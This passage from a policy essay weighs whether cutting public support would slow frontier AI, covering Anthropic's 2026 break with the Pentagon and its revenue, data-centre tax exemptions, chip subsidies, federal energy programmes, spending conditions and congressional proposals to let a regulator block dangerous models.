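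The break was never complete. Anthropic announced a powerful new model, Mythos, on 7 April. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, soon began using it.

### Revenue and models after the break

Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the dispute. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

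The company's total revenue nevertheless rose very fast:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First (the break came on 27 February) | $4.7 billion | not given |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

These figures show that the company could do without the Pentagon's money, but its revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. If the dispute left revenue permanently 10 percent below what it would have been, then at the third quarter's rate of growth, the company would have reached each level of revenue about 25 days late.

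The dispute is unlikely to explain the slower growth in the third quarter, since growth was fastest immediately after the break. Anthropic made an operating loss of $536 million in that quarter, but *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes the loss to the company needing more computing power than it expected. Buying that power at short notice led to a $5 billion charge, 25 times the most Anthropic could have received under its Pentagon agreement.

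Anthropic also announced Mythos less than six weeks after the break, though it must have done most of the work before the dispute peaked. By October it had also released Claude Opus 5.5, which is better evidence that losing the contract had not delayed its research.

Judge Lin suspended the wider measures after only four weeks, so we can infer little from the figures about what would have happened if every defence contractor had been forced to drop Anthropic for a year. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

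Investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November. Unlike the disappointing products of the late 1980s, the dispute gave them no reason to doubt the technology. Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and complained that the company would not let the military use them freely.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, so the government was changing suppliers rather than trying to slow AI. Even if Anthropic had lost billions of dollars, much of that money might have gone to a competitor building similar models.

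### Tax exemptions for data centres

More than 30 American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption is valuable because companies replace their chips every few years and would otherwise pay the tax each time. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the state legislature's auditors.

If every state ended its exemption and charged 6 percent sales tax, roughly the rate in northern Virginia, a company with a fixed budget could buy about 5.7 percent less equipment. If its spending were instead growing by 84 percent a year, as it was for the largest companies in late 2026, the company would make up the difference in about five weeks. The real delay would be shorter, since companies also spend money abroad and on things the tax doesn't cover.

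A single state's tax exemption matters much more to that state than to the industry. In 2019 Virginia's auditors estimated that 90 percent of the data-centre investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Many of those data centres could have gone to another state, so the estimate is about where companies build. If Virginia lost 90 centres and other states gained 85, the country would lose only five. The move would hardly affect an AI developer that rents computing power over the internet.

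Attempts to end data centres' tax exemptions have had mixed results. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend new exemptions for two years, but the governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Minnesota stopped exempting the electricity that large data centres use but extended the exemption for their equipment. Opponents usually object to the lost revenue, the strain on the power grid or the small number of permanent jobs, and few aim to slow AI research.

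Neither state is a clean test of a full repeal. A good study would compare the change in construction after a repeal with the change in neighbouring states, then check whether the missing projects were built elsewhere, to avoid counting data centres that moved as never built.

The federal government also gives a large tax break to companies in every industry. Under a law passed in July 2025, they can deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income in the year they buy it. A company that buys $100 billion of chips saves $21 billion in tax that year, at the federal rate of 21 percent. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same $21 billion over that period. With interest at 5 percent, getting the money early is worth about $1.9 billion, or 2 percent of the purchase price.

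Ending this tax break would therefore raise the long-run cost of chips only slightly, but a company already spending more cash than it earns would have to find another $16.8 billion in the first year. That could briefly slow construction if lenders were nervous. The change would also affect factories, farms and every other business that buys equipment.

### Chips, land and electricity

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip factories in the United States. This is the largest direct subsidy connected with AI, although many of the factories make chips for cars, phones and weapons. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, won up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona, which is 4 percent of the $165 billion total it later said it would invest there.

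These subsidies mainly affect where companies make chips. If the United States had refused to pay, TSMC could have kept expanding in Taiwan. The world might have gained slightly less capacity, and chip supply would have been more exposed to a war or an earthquake there. Ending the subsidies now would also have little effect on chip supply for a year or two, because a factory takes several years to build.

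In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Companies would pay for the buildings. Land costs little compared with a data centre full of chips, but a site with a power connection may save a developer years of waiting. Withdrawing the land could therefore cause a long delay, unless the developer found another site with electricity.

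The effect of federal loans for power plants is also easy to overestimate. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy for 20 years. The owner, Constellation, had announced the restart more than a year before the loan, which lowered the cost of a project that the agreement with Microsoft had probably made possible.

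President Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery by connecting the national laboratories' computers and data to AI systems. The department announced more than $320 million for related work that December, and 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed agreements to take part. The companies may gain customers and experience with scientific data. Cancelling the programme would hurt the laboratories' research much more than the companies' finances.

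The table compares some of these sums with the five companies' capital spending. The sums come from different years, and some cover several years, so the percentages give only a rough idea of scale.

| Public support | Amount | Share of $828 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department agreements with four AI companies | up to $800 million | 0.1% |
| Virginia's data centre exemption, fiscal 2023 | $928 million | 0.1% |
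| Chip factory grants under the 2022 act | $39 billion over several years | 4.7% |
| Loan for the Three Mile Island reactor | $1 billion, which the owner must repay | 0.1% |
| Genesis Mission funding announced in December 2025 | more than $320 million | less than 0.1% |

### Public money as a condition

A government can also use its money to influence how companies behave. For instance, it could buy AI only from developers that let outside experts test their models, much as the 2026 policy on virus research attaches conditions to universities' funding.

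Universities accept such conditions because they need the money. Anthropic gave up an agreement worth at most $100 million a year when its annual revenue was heading for tens of billions of dollars. A company in that position can refuse any condition that would cost it more than the contract is worth. A smaller firm that sells mainly to the military would find it much harder to refuse.

Conditions can also make AI less safe. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The government was using its purchasing power to remove limits that a developer considered necessary for safety. A later administration could demand stricter limits, but companies may not want to redesign their products around terms that change with each election.

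Judge Lin's ruling suggests that the government, though free to choose what it pays for, may not use that choice to punish a company for its opinions. But the appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, so this limit is still in dispute.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI by threatening to withhold funding. In 2025 senators considered denying some federal broadband money to states that enforced their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. If the order works, it will probably speed up AI, or at least remove some rules that might have slowed it.

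States can challenge such conditions in court. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court required conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money, because the state would have no real choice. A president who adds conditions that Congress never approved is in a weaker legal position.

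A state's decision may also depend on how much it would lose. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, might give up some broadband money to keep a law it cares about. A poor rural state may need the money more, but developers can usually ignore its laws more easily than California's.

### Why Congress is considering the power to block models

By early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. None had become law, and none depended on withholding money. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by Transformer, a news site about AI, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside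 AI companies, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The main reason for this approach is probably that a legal power to block a model applies to every developer, even one that takes no public money. The government can also use it against a particular model, whereas ending grants, contracts and tax breaks would mostly hurt others.

Investors seem to take the government's power to shut Anthropic down more seriously than a lost contract. Fortune's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this power as a new problem for the company's share sale. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could disrupt its business and reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

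The power to block models is also easier to abuse. The officials who tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers over a contract dispute could have hurt the company more by refusing to approve its next model. A regulator would therefore need clear standards for what counts as dangerous, and companies would need a quick way to appeal. The regulator would also need skilled staff and secure access to the models, which cost far more than declining to buy something.

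Congress would have to fund all this every year. A later Congress could leave the law in place but attach a rider to a spending bill that forbids the regulator to spend money on enforcing it, and withdrawing government funding in that way would speed up frontier AI.
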